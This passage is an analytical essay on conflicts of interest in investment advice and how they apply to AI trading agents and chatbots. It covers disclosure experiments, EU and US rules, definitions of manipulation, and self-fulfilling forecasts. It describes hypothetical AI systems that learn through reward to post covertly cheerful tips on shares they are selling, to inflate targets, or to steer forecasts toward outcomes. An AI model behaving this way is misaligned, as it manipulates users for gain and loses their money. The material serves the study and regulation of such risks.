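The second and third traders publish the same words and sell at the same price. The only difference is that one of them placed the order before the tweet, so the test is useful for judging an AI trading agent. We could find a conflict in its order log even if nobody could say what the agent believed or intended.

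The test is also easy to evade. A trader who always plans to sell at the first jump can wait until after the tweet to place the order, then claim to be the third trader. This excuse might work once, but it would have been hard to believe from Campbell, who had written about 21 companies and in almost every case sold at least some of his new shares within five days.

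## What disclosure does and where it fails

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is disclosure: telling readers about the adviser's interest so they can discount the advice. The Supreme Court relied on it in *Capital Gains*, and Congress relied on it in Section 17(b). Disclosure is inexpensive and lets advisers keep their positions. But it protects readers only if they know how much to discount the advice, and most of the evidence suggests they don't.

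### What a reader would need to know

The listener in the cheap-talk model knows the size of the conflict, b, and so is never fooled. Disclosure is meant to put real readers in the same position. Even if it did, the advice would still be imprecise. When b is 0.1, for example, a listener who knows this still hears only "weak" or "strong".

To work out a discount for a share tip, a reader needs to know at least:

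- whether the adviser gains from a rise or a fall
- how large the position is, compared with the adviser's wealth
- when the adviser took it, because someone who bought yesterday may have done so with the tip in mind
- when, or at what price, the adviser plans to close it
- whether anyone else is paying for the advice.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a share trades at $12 and an adviser reports that it is worth $15. Suppose also that someone has checked thousands of old reports and worked out how much each kind of adviser exaggerates.

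| The adviser's situation | Usual exaggeration | Value after the discount | Worth buying at $12? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no position | $0 | $15 | Yes |
| Owns shares and will keep them for a year | $1 | $14 | Yes |
| Bought yesterday and will sell tomorrow | $4 | $11 | No |

The sentence "we may hold positions in companies we discuss" fits all three rows. A reader who thinks the rows are equally likely will value the share at the average, $13.33, and buy it. Buying is a mistake if the adviser is selling tomorrow. Using the average is also unfair to the adviser with no position, because the reader marks down an honest estimate by $1.67.

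Real disclaimers are often this vague. Cain quotes a disclaimer from the broker Charles Schwab warning that the firm, its staff and its consultants "may have" positions and might buy from or sell to customers. Prosecutors saw the same weakness in Andrew Left's use of "may".

More specific warnings are not always enough. Cain and Don Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after showing them a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer in a particular direction, and others read only that the person "may have been trying" to influence them. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and neither warning made a significant difference. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

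The table's middle column is an even bigger problem, because hardly any reader has those figures. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, point out that people need some model of how advisers behave before they can discount advice correctly. Without one, they may ignore the disclosure.

### When disclosure makes the advice worse

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published the best-known experiment on disclosure in 2005. In it, 147 students played a game with six jars of coins. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more the closer their estimates were to its true value.

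Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in one version of the game a note in large, bold type told the estimator so. Advisers also gave a private estimate, with a bonus for accuracy. These are the averages from Cain's dissertation:

| | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
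| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4.00, but estimators corrected for only about $2.67 of that increase. They also made more scattered guesses and earned less.

Loewenstein and colleagues give two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after a disclosure. Advisers who expect the audience to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel less guilty because the audience has been warned. In a follow-up experiment, people judged misleading advice less unethical when a disclosure came first.

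A trading agent presumably wouldn't feel guilty in either case, but it could easily learn the first response. If readers start discounting every target price by 20%, a system trained by reinforcement learning to make money will earn more by raising its targets.

The coin experiment was flawed because people generally underestimated the jars, which held $18.16 on average, so inflated suggestions often pushed estimators towards the truth. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, used house prices instead, and estimators again earned less after a disclosure. Sunita Sah repeated that study in 2019 and also found that advisers were more biased when they had to disclose, but found little or no effect on the estimates. In the pooled data from the two studies, disclosure still left estimators financially worse off. The finding about advisers is therefore fairly solid,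 and the harm to the people they advise is probably real but smaller than the coin experiment suggests.

### Pressure to go along

People can also hear a disclosure as a request to help the adviser. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain offered people a choice between two lotteries, one with much better prizes. Some advisers would win a prize only if the other person picked the worse lottery. When these advisers recommended it, 53% of people followed the advice if the conflict was secret, and 81% did if the adviser had disclosed it. People trusted the advice less after a disclosure, but they felt uncomfortable refusing it while the adviser watched.

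Several changes reduced this pressure. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) reports that compliance fell from 84% to 52% when the disclosure came from a third party. In another experiment, it fell from 88% to 50% when people could change their minds after the adviser had left. A chatbot's users are already alone when they decide, so they probably feel less pressure than people facing a human adviser. It would still be sensible for the platform, rather than the chatbot, to give the warning.

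Some disclosures even increase trust. In an experiment with about 450 men, 65% chose surgery for prostate cancer after watching a surgeon explain the options. This rose to 74% when the surgeon admitted a bias towards surgery, because the men took the admission as a sign of expertise. "I own this share" could easily have a similar effect, since it suggests the adviser is confident. A partial fix is to add that the law requires the disclosure. *Disclosures About Disclosures* (Taha and Petrocelli, 2015) found that people discounted advice more when they were told this.

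### Investors who took ratings literally

Evidence from real markets also suggests that small investors discount analysts' advice too little. *Are small investors naive about incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) studied trading on the New York Stock Exchange after analysts rated a share. Analysts had reasons to be generous, particularly if their bank was selling new shares for the company. Large traders bought after a "strong buy", did nothing after a "buy" and sold after a "hold". Small traders bought after a "strong buy" or a "buy" and did nothing after a "hold".

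According to the 2004 version of the study, large traders were even warier when the analyst's bank had a deal with the company, whereas small traders made no distinction. Information about these deals was public but took some effort to find. That effort can't fully explain the small traders' behavior, because only 4.5% of all ratings were negative, and anyone who noticed this could have guessed that "hold" was bad news.

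The study identified small investors only by the size of their trades, and it did not test the effect of a prominent warning.

### When disclosure helps

Unlike advisers in the coin and house experiments, those in *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) could avoid a conflict of interest. They told another person how many dots were in a large grid, and chose whether to be paid for accuracy or for getting that person to guess far too high. When the choice was secret, 63% chose the conflicted deal, compared with 33% when they had to disclose it. The people they advised were also right more often when the choice had to be disclosed, 35% of the time compared with 14%.

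Professionals may also behave better than students playing a role. In other experiments, Sah found that disclosure typically reduced bias among working financial and medical advisers, whose professional norms are to put clients first. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found no effect in either direction in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that the experiments favourable to disclosure tend to make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying.

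The studies suggest that disclosure does more to discourage advisers from taking on a conflict than to help readers correct for one. That is mildly encouraging for AI, because the operator of a chatbot or trading agent can usually decide whether it has a position. But much of the deterrent effect in these experiments came from shame and professional norms, which may not influence an anonymous operator.

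### Warnings about AI advisers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbots to tell people that they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether this protects people. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot secretly instructed to argue for a particular policy. The chatbot moved their opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label identifying it as an AI, and by 13.1 points with one. Nearly all the participants realised it was an AI even without the label.

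A third group also saw the chatbot's actual instructions, including the one to conceal its goal. Their opinions moved by only 6.3 points.

This is one of the more promising results for disclosure, but the chatbot had no information about which people had seen its instructions, so it couldn't adjust its arguments to compensate, as the advisers with the coin jars could. Halving the effect is also not necessarily the right discount, because if the chatbot's facts were accurate, some people may have ignored good arguments.

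Other warnings have had less effect. In the e-book experiment, "Sponsored" labels and a warning barely reduced purchases of the promoted books. Salvi and colleagues also asked people to identify the books the chatbot had favoured, and average accuracy was only 35% even with the labels. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that detailed warnings about a flattering chatbot changed what people thought of it but did not reliably make them less likely to follow its advice.

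The e-book result may be less worrying than it looks, because the sponsored books were as good as the others on average, so people had no strong reason to avoid them. But the chatbot in the policy experiment had instructions to hide what it was doing, and people who saw those instructions had good reason to be suspicious.

### Remedies that change the incentive

A stronger approach is to remove the conflict or make it less profitable.

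Fixed fees stop an adviser from earning more by recommending one product over another. The United Kingdom has banned commissions on most retail investment advice since the end of 2012. But a fixed fee doesn't stop the adviser from trading for its own profit. Harry Schwarzmann's subscribers paid a flat $18 a year, and his firm still traded on its newsletter.

A settlement between US regulators and twelve investment banks in 2003 and 2004 was mainly meant to **separate research from the business that profits from it**. Analysts had been praising companies to help their banks win those companies' business. The settlement cost the banks $1.5 billion (Stempel, *Two investment banks seek freedom from US SEC analyst research settlement*, 2025). It also required barriers between analysts and bankers, standard disclosures, and money for independent research (Freshfields, *SEC Retires Global Research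 Analyst Settlement*, 2025).

Independent research gives investors a second opinion, which can help them see that the first one is biased. Loewenstein and colleagues found that a second opinion helped only when people received both opinions at once, they knew which adviser had a conflict of interest, and the biased advice was clearly biased.

In December 2025, the SEC agreed to end the settlement's remaining restrictions. The banks had argued that newer rules made the restrictions unnecessary, according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC agrees to ease long standing research analyst restrictions on major banks* (2025). Robert Cook, who runs FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed with the banks in *Time to Move On*. FINRA enforces those newer rules.

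A related SEC rule from 2003, Regulation AC, requires analysts to certify that a report reflects their personal views and to state whether their pay depends on the recommendation. The statement about pay is useful, but the certification is less so because an adviser can engage in scalping while believing the recommendation. It's also unclear what it would mean for an AI system to certify its personal views.

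Waiting periods deal with scalping more directly. In the profit formula, they set *a* to zero, so only the gain from being right remains. The adviser who made $2,000 on bad advice by selling at once would lose $1,000 instead.

The wait has to be long enough for the advice's effect on the price to fade. A US rule introduced in 2002 barred analysts from trading shares in a company they covered from 30 days before a report until five days after it. FINRA replaced it with more flexible requirements in 2015. Five days may be too short, since some of the effect of Cramer's recommendations took weeks to fade. A waiting rule also has to cover options and short sales, because an adviser could otherwise use them to lock in the inflated price without selling the shares they already own.

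**Banning advisers from holding positions** is simpler but would do more harm. It would put activist short sellers out of business and end their work uncovering fraud. A ban seems much less harmful for general-purpose chatbots. Their operators don't need trading profits to pay for answers about shares, so banning trading around those answers would lose little useful research.

### What Europe requires

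European law mostly relies on disclosure. Article 20 of the Market Abuse Regulation requires people who produce or spread investment recommendations to present them objectively and disclose their interests. More detailed rules from 2016 require professional analysts to state whether they have a net long or short position larger than 0.5% of the company's share capital. Smaller positions may also need to be disclosed, because anyone producing a recommendation must disclose whatever could reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity.

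Readers learn more under these rules than they would from "we may hold positions". Professionals must also explain what period a recommendation covers, but that period is for the reader's investment, and advisers needn't say how long they will keep their own. An analyst could disclose a long position, recommend a share for the next twelve months and sell their own shares a week later. The sale might later be found to breach the separate scalping provision, but readers would not have known from the disclosure to expect it.

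The rules were written for people and firms, and using an AI system doesn't exempt a firm from them. The Dutch regulator, AFM, says firms remain fully accountable for what their systems do, however complex. It also warns that general-purpose chatbots can seem authoritative without giving users the protections of regulated advice.

### The American proposal that went further

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule for brokers and investment advisers that use AI and similar technology to deal with investors. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), the rule was meant to stop firms from using the technology to influence investors for the firms' benefit at the investors' expense. Firms would have had to eliminate such conflicts or neutralise their effects, because disclosure alone would not have satisfied the rule.

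An investment app can try thousands of messages and keep the ones that make customers trade most. Telling customers about this would not help them much, since they couldn't know which message they would have seen otherwise. Automated investment advisers also have ordinary conflicts of interest. *Agentic AI* (2026) notes that many earn money from investment funds run by their owners, or by placing customers' spare cash in accounts that pay below-market interest.

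Opponents said the proposal covered far too much, with a definition of the technology so broad that it might include a spreadsheet. The Insured Retirement Institute, an industry group, said the proposal would impose heavy compliance costs and could discourage innovation, according to 401k Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*. Brokers and advisers also had existing duties to act in their clients' interests.

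The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025 and said that any future action would require a new proposal. The complaint about breadth was reasonable, but a narrower rule could have addressed it, such as one covering only systems that learn from how customers react. Those systems are the most likely to find a profitable form of influence that nobody planned. The existing duties still apply, but they are hard to enforce against a bias that the firm hasn't noticed.

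### What an AI adviser could disclose

A human adviser's plan to sell may exist only in their head, and they can change it at any time. A trading agent's operator could file an exit rule with a broker before the agent posts, and the broker could reject any order that breaks the rule. The agent could then tell readers, for example, "I own 1,000 shares, bought yesterday at $10. I can't sell any before 1 March."

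People can make similar commitments by contract, but an operator can go further and publish the code that decides when the agent sells. This works best when the code is a simple rule. If a neural network makes the decision, even the operator may be unable to predict when the agent will sell, so a limit enforced by the broker would be more informative than the code.

If the operator publishes an exact exit price, other traders could sell just before the agent does. The operator could instead publish a cryptographic hash of the agent's exit rule and reveal the rule later. That would prove that the plan existed before the post, but it would not help readers discount the advice when they read it.

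An agent could also publish a live record of its holdings, as some crypto agents in effect do by trading from public wallets. The record would have to include hedges and the owner's other accounts, because the owner could otherwise use them to bet against the agent's advice. For chatbots that recommend products, the policy experiment suggests publishing the system prompt. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that such a disclosure is reliable only if the company making it is honest, and argue that it should be binding and open to audit.

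Most people won't read a trading log or a system prompt, just as small investors didn't look up which banks their analysts worked for. But software can easily read a log, so a broker's app could check it and warn a customer that the agent recommending a share has an order to sell it this afternoon. Most disclaimers leave out such planned sales.

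## Defining manipulation for a system whose motives are unclear

The jury that convicted Andrew Left could read his private messages about making "fast money". A trading agent may leave no such messages, and it's debatable whether it has motives at all. Disclosure rules avoid this problem because they depend only on what the adviser told people. But they don't define what makes some advice manipulative, or settle whether advice can be manipulative when nobody planned it.

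Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable choice. They disagree about what manipulation is, and most of their definitions assume a human manipulator.

### Three philosophical accounts

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which works on people in a way they aren't conscious of and "couldn't easily become aware of" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). They define it this way because people can choose to resist an attempt to influence them or go along with it only if they notice it.

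However, nagging and guilt trips are easy to notice, and most people would call them manipulative. Radim Belohrad answers that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. This version fits scalping well, because readers know that someone is recommending a share but not that the adviser plans to sell as soon as they buy.

Robert Noggle's 1996 account of manipulation assumes that there are better and worse ways to form beliefs, desires and emotions. For example, beliefs should follow the evidence, and fear should match the danger. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these standards, as the manipulator understands them. Manipulation is therefore similar to lying, in which someone tries to spread a belief they think is false.

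Noggle's account can explain how true statements manipulate people. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who tells you about real, recent plane crashes because they don't want you to board a plane. On Noggle's view, this is manipulative because the speaker is trying to make you more afraid than they think you should be.

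In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk objects that people can be manipulated while reasoning perfectly well. Suppose a politician doesn't care about the environment but finds that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it, and they elect her. Klenk thinks she manipulated the voters, even though they were right to accept good arguments.

Klenk therefore treats manipulation as a kind of negligence. Manipulators choose how to influence someone without aiming to reveal reasons to that person. They may not want to mislead anyone, but they are indifferent to whether they inform people, so manipulation can be unintentional.

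This is promising for AI, because we can often know what a system's training rewarded even if we can't know what the system wants. If the training rewarded only profit, it favoured informative posts only where informing people was profitable. The main drawback is that the account may count too much as manipulation. A lawyer who makes sound arguments only because a client is paying looks a lot like Klenk's politician.

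### Reading an incentive off a diagram

Carroll and colleagues did not try to settle on one definition. They reviewed earlier ones and found four ingredients that a definition for AI systems might include:

- **Incentive:** changing people's beliefs or behaviour raises the reward that the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** the system acts as if it were planning to bring about that change.
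- **Covertness:** people don't know how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** the influence leaves people worse off.

Researchers can identify an incentive by drawing a causal influence diagram. It contains the system's decisions, the things in the world that those decisions affect, and the reward, with arrows running from causes to effects. The system has an incentive to influence something if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to its reward. For a trading agent that posts about a share and then sells it, the path is:

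post → readers' beliefs → price at which the agent sells → profit

If the agent instead holds the share until its lasting value emerges, its post still affects readers and the price, but that price doesn't affect the agent's profit because the agent doesn't sell at it. In the profit formula, raising p1 by a dollar adds aN dollars to the profit, so the agent's incentive to raise the price grows with the number of shares it sells at p1.

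When a chatbot earns commissions, its answer affects the user's opinion of the product, which affects whether the user buys it and generates a commission. Whether the commission affects the chatbot's own reward depends on its training. If the operator keeps the money and never uses sales figures to train the chatbot, only the operator has an incentive.

The chatbot can still acquire a motive indirectly. Suppose the operator tries out ten versions every month and keeps whichever sells most. After a year, the operator will probably have a very persuasive chatbot, even if each version's training ignored sales. Carroll and colleagues raise a similar concern about systems that recommend posts and videos, where repeated retraining and tuning could favour manipulative strategies that raise the company's profits.

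A developer can remove the path, for instance by not letting a trading agent post, or hide it by training the system as if its outputs had no effect on people. Training an agent only on old price records would hide the path, since those prices can't react to its posts. But the agent could learn the connection later if its operator kept training it on live results.

An incentive doesn't prove that a system acts on it, because the system may lack the data or ability to do so. Whoever draws the diagram also has to decide what to include, and a system may not divide the world into "beliefs" and "preferences" as we do. When Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2023, nobody had applied these diagrams to language models.

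### Intent, covertness and harm

A trading agent that tries messages at random will sometimes post a cheerful one. Carroll and colleagues include intent in their account of manipulation partly to separate such accidents from a systematic pattern, and they stress that the word does not imply that the system has a mind.

Hal Ashton, one of the co-authors, had earlier proposed a test of intent based on criminal law. An AI system intends a result if:

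1. it could have done something else
2. it can observe whether the result occurs
3. it foresees that its action will cause the result
4. the result benefits it.

An agent that posts cheerful messages and then watches the price easily meets most of these conditions. Foresight is harder to meet, because a simple program might store only the average profit that followed cheerful posts, without predicting anything about readers.

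Another approach relies on the system's behaviour rather than its internal workings. Kenton and colleagues define an agent roughly as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose that gloomy posts began to raise prices instead of cheerful ones, and that after more training the agent switched to gloomy posts. This would be good evidence that it had written cheerful posts because they raised prices.

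Covertness is a matter of degree. Readers may know that an AI wrote a post about a share without knowing that the AI owns the share, or that its training rewarded it for their reaction. It's unclear which of these facts they must be unaware of for the influence to count as covert. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) treats covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but not as a requirement, because people can recognise a guilt trip and still give in to it.

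Harm depends on what you compare the result with. A reader who makes money on a scalper's tip is better off than if the adviser had said nothing, but may be worse off than if the adviser had recommended the best share available.

### What the EU AI Act bans

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law, lists harmful manipulation and deception first among nine banned practices. The ban took effect in February 2025. Enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

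The ban appears in Article 5(1)(a). The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the aim or the effect of seriously impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
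- This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, and financial harm counts.

The word "purposefully" seems to require a purpose. Franklin and colleagues, commenting on a 2023 draft, suggested identifying manipulative techniques by their incentive, intent and covertness. The Commission reads the word more broadly, to cover techniques that "objectively aim" to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice, even when no human meant the system to use them. It cites Carroll and colleagues for the point that systems can pick up manipulative techniques from their training data, and adds that systems can also learn them through reinforcement learning from human feedback.

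The ban does not cover "merely incidental" manipulation, provided the company has taken suitable precautions against significant harm. The company would find it hard to claim that exception for a trading agent that regularly profited from the reaction to its posts.

The requirement of significant harm excludes much more. Suppose an agent's posts lead 10,000 people to buy ten shares each at $12, when the shares are worth $9. Together they lose $300,000, but each loses only $30. The Commission considers the number of victims relevant, but it also expects the effect on each individual to be material and significant. A $30 loss probably doesn't meet that standard, so an agent could take a little money from many people without breaking this particular law.

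The explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 29* also gives advertisers some protection, specifying that common and lawful commercial practices, such as advertising, are not manipulative in themselves. EU consumer law may matter more for chatbots that sell things, because it has no threshold of significant harm.

### Four cases

The differences between these accounts are easier to see in particular cases:

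- **The open short seller** publishes accurate criticism of a company, tells readers about the short position, and keeps it until the truth comes out.
- **The sincere scalper** buys a share, recommends it as a good long-term investment, and sells within the hour as planned. The scalper believes the recommendation but doesn't tell readers about the trades.
- **The cheerful agent** is an AI system whose training rewarded trading profit. It has learned to post accurate but relentlessly cheerful messages about shares it is about to sell. Nobody told it to do this, and readers don't know that it owns the shares.
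- **The paid chatbot** recommends products. Its operator earns a commission on each sale and uses sales figures to train it. A notice on the site reads "we may earn a commission".

Since Carroll and colleagues don't combine their four ingredients into a definition, the table uses the strictest combination, which requires all of them.

| Is it manipulative? | Open short seller | Sincere scalper | Cheerful agent | Paid chatbot |
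|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, if hiding the plan is enough | Yes, unless manipulation must be intentional | Yes, if users can't tell how commissions affect the answers |
| Making people fall short of good reasoning (Noggle) | No | Probably not | No clear answer | No clear answer |
| Indifference to revealing reasons (Klenk) | Probably not | Yes, if the expected price jump decided the choice | Yes | Yes, if the training rewarded only sales |
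| Incentive, intent, covertness and harm | No | Only if readers end up worse off | Probably, if readers lose money | Only if buyers end up worse off |
| Article 5 of the AI Act | Not covered, because no AI is involved | Not covered, because no AI is involved | Possibly, if the harm is significant | Rarely |

The open short seller doesn't count as a manipulator under any of the accounts, though this is least certain under Klenk's, because a short seller who would have used any argument that worked resembles the politician. But one who holds the position until the truth emerges makes money only if the criticism is right, and so has a good reason to look for sound evidence.

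Accounts of manipulation disagree about the sincere scalper. On Noggle's view, the scalper isn't trying to make readers reason badly, because the scalper thinks they have good reasons to buy. The best case against the scalper is that readers mistakenly assume the scalper will keep the shares, and the scalper relies on this. The AI Act doesn't apply to a human scalper, but the EU's Market Abuse Regulation does if the recommendation appears in the media.

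Noggle's account is the hardest to apply to the two AI systems because it depends on what the manipulator thinks people ought to believe or feel, and the cheerful agent may have no opinion about that. We could use the operator's opinion instead, but the operator may not know what the agent has learned.

### Judging the arrangement instead of the motive

The trouble with motives suggests judging advice by the arrangement that produced it. The argument goes like this:

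1. A gain from being believed can bend advice without anyone intending it.
2. The audience can't inspect the adviser's motives.
3. When the adviser is an AI system, even its makers often can't.
4. So we should judge the advice by what the adviser gains from it, how that gain affects it, and what the audience knows, rather than by the adviser's motives.

There is good support for the claim that advisers' gains can bias their advice even when they don't intend it. The Supreme Court accepted in 1963 that advisers may not know their own motives, and Goldstein's trading programs learned to profit from followers without being instructed to. One objection is that every salesperson gains from being believed, so judging manipulation by gains would make selling shoes manipulative.

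If gaining from a belief were enough to make advice manipulative, ordinary sales talk would count as manipulation. But customers in a shoe shop know that the assistant wants to sell them shoes, and can allow for that when they hear praise. They don't know that one brand pays the assistant double. If that bonus changes which shoes the assistant recommends, "manipulative" seems a fair description, even if the assistant has come to like the brand. A definition of manipulation must therefore also include what the audience knows.

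Courts can sometimes inspect motives that an audience can't. Germany's Federal Court of Justice inferred an editor's purpose from how quickly he sold, and the jury in Left's case had his messages. Criminal courts usually have to make such judgments, since guilt normally requires intent. Financial regulation is less uniform. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

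Readers can't wait for a trial, though. Left tweeted about Nvidia in 2018, and the jury didn't reach its verdict until 2026. The point about criminal guilt is a good reason to require intent for punishment, but not to include it in the definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly treats which influences are manipulative and when and why manipulation is wrong as separate questions. A court could find that an agent's posts were manipulative, order the operator to stop them, and decide separately whether the operator knew enough to deserve punishment.

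Requiring the AI system itself to have a guilty mind would be worse. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, thinks that proving criminal intent in an AI system may be impossible. Requiring proof of the operator's intent in every case would also make operators safer if they avoided finding out what their systems had learned.

The European Commission acknowledges that it's often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision, which gives some support to the claim that even the system's makers often can't inspect its motives. But if we define intent by how a system responds to consequences, as Kenton and colleagues' approach suggests, we don't need to find its motives. A developer could test for intent by changing how a trading agent's posts affect prices and seeing whether the posts change.

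This objection is partly right, and the claim will weaken if such experiments become easier. For now, readers can't run them, and regulators would need access to the system. Ashton's test also requires knowing what the system foresees, which is often hidden. More importantly, the experiments measure whether the agent's gain affects its advice. That matters to readers whether or not anyone calls it intent, so a definition can use the measurement without settling whether the agent has motives.

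### A working definition and its costs

These replies suggest the following definition:

*Advice is manipulative if a gain from being believed, or a payment for giving the advice, has changed it, and the audience doesn't know enough about that gain or payment to allow for the change.*

"Changed" means that, without the gain, the adviser would have chosen different facts, a different product, a different tone or a different moment to speak. The change can come from a deliberate plan, wishful thinking or training. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a gain has changed the advice, so it seems reasonable to presume that an undisclosed gain has done so unless the adviser can show otherwise.

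Under this definition, the open short seller is not manipulative. The seller profits almost entirely from being right, and although a faster fall in the price would reduce the cost of borrowing the shares, readers know about the position. The cheerful agent is manipulative. So is the paid chatbot if training on sales has changed its answers, because users learn very little about how they changed from "we may earn a commission". The sincere scalper is manipulative if the expected jump in price influenced which share they chose or how they described it. Under the presumption, the scalper has to show that it didn't, perhaps by pointing to identical recommendations they made before they planned to trade.

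The definition covers only advisers with something to gain, so it leaves out a prankster who invents a rumour about a bank for no gain, even though the rumour can do great damage. It also leaves out most guilt trips, so it can't replace a general account of manipulation.

It can be unfair to honest advisers. A scalper with only one good idea might have given the same advice without holding a position, but would struggle to prove it. Disclosing the planned sale would solve the problem, but it would reduce the scalper's profit because fewer readers would rush to buy.

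**The test requires a comparison that may not exist.** We can imagine what a columnist would write if she owned no shares, but an agent trained purely for profit might never have posted anything without the prospect of gain. A tester would have to choose a substitute, such as the same agent with no position, and that choice could affect the result.

**It's unclear how much the audience must know about the adviser's gain.** Most experiments on disclosure suggest that people fail to discount advice correctly even after a warning, so hardly any disclosure would meet a standard that requires them to correct for the gain. A standard that only requires mentioning the gain would accept a phrase like "may hold positions". A sensible middle course is to require enough information for readers to work out the direction and rough size of the bias, though many would still be misled.

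Finally, **the definition doesn't require harm**. A reader could make money by following a scalper's tip and still have been manipulated. If the definition depended on the outcome, nobody could call the advice manipulative until the share price had settled.

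## Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose an adviser owns nothing, takes no commission and is rewarded only for accuracy. This works well for events that a forecast can't affect. But if people act on the forecast and their actions affect the event, the adviser can be rewarded for a forecast that came true because people believed it.

The best-known example is a bank run. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes the fictional Last National Bank, which is solvent until a rumour spreads that it is failing. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queues frighten others, and the bank collapses within two days. Anyone who predicted the collapse can then cite it as proof that they were right from the start. Merton notes that predictions about people can change what they do, whereas predictions about Halley's comet don't change its orbit.

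### Forecasts that stay correct

Computer scientists call this performative prediction, a term from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). In one of the paper's examples, a lender judges an applicant to be risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

An honest forecast in such a case has to be a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the chance p of a run on a bank. Readers react, and the chance becomes:

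p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A forecast of 30% reassures people and lowers the chance to about 25%, so it is wrong. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all turn out exactly right. The newspaper can therefore honestly print any of these three, and the bank's future depends on which it chooses.

Sometimes no honest forecast is possible, because the response to any forecast would make it wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified Covid-19 example. If the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, the government imposes social distancing and the outbreak doesn't happen. If the forecast is 50% or lower, the government does nothing and the outbreak happens.

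### Why a reward for accuracy can backfire

A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the stated probability and what then happened. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who reports p scores −(1 − p)² if the event happens and −p² if it doesn't, so a perfect score is zero. If the true chance is q, the average score is:

−(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² is the penalty for misstating the chance. The term q(1 − q) is the penalty for the event being unpredictable, which is 0.25 for a coin toss and zero for a certainty. Normally the forecaster can't affect q, so the best report is p = q. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if honest reports get the best average score.

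Now let the report move the chance:

q = 0.5 + s(p − 0.5)

Here s measures the forecaster's influence. At s = 0 nobody reacts, and at s = 1 people make any forecast come true. For any s below 1, the only fixed point is 0.5. The gap p − q equals (1 − s)(p − 0.5), and q(1 − q) equals 0.25 − s²(p − 0.5)². Putting these into the average score gives:

−0.25 + (2s − 1)(p − 0.5)²

If s is below one half, moving the report away from 0.5 lowers the score, so the forecaster does best by being honest. If s is above one half, moving it away raises the score, and the best reports are 0% and 100%.

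| Influence (s) | Chance of the event after a forecast of 100% | Average score for saying 100% | Average score for an honest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 0.3 | 65% | −0.35 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 75% | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.8 | 90% | −0.10 | −0.25 |

In the bottom row, the forecaster says 100% when the chance is 90%. This error adds only 0.01 to the penalty, and the forecast cuts the part due to unpredictability from 0.25 to 0.09. The rule is meant to reward knowledge of the world, but it also rewards making the world more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call these two ways of being accurate learning and steering. The forecaster has no reason to prefer either outcome, because saying 0% earns the same score.

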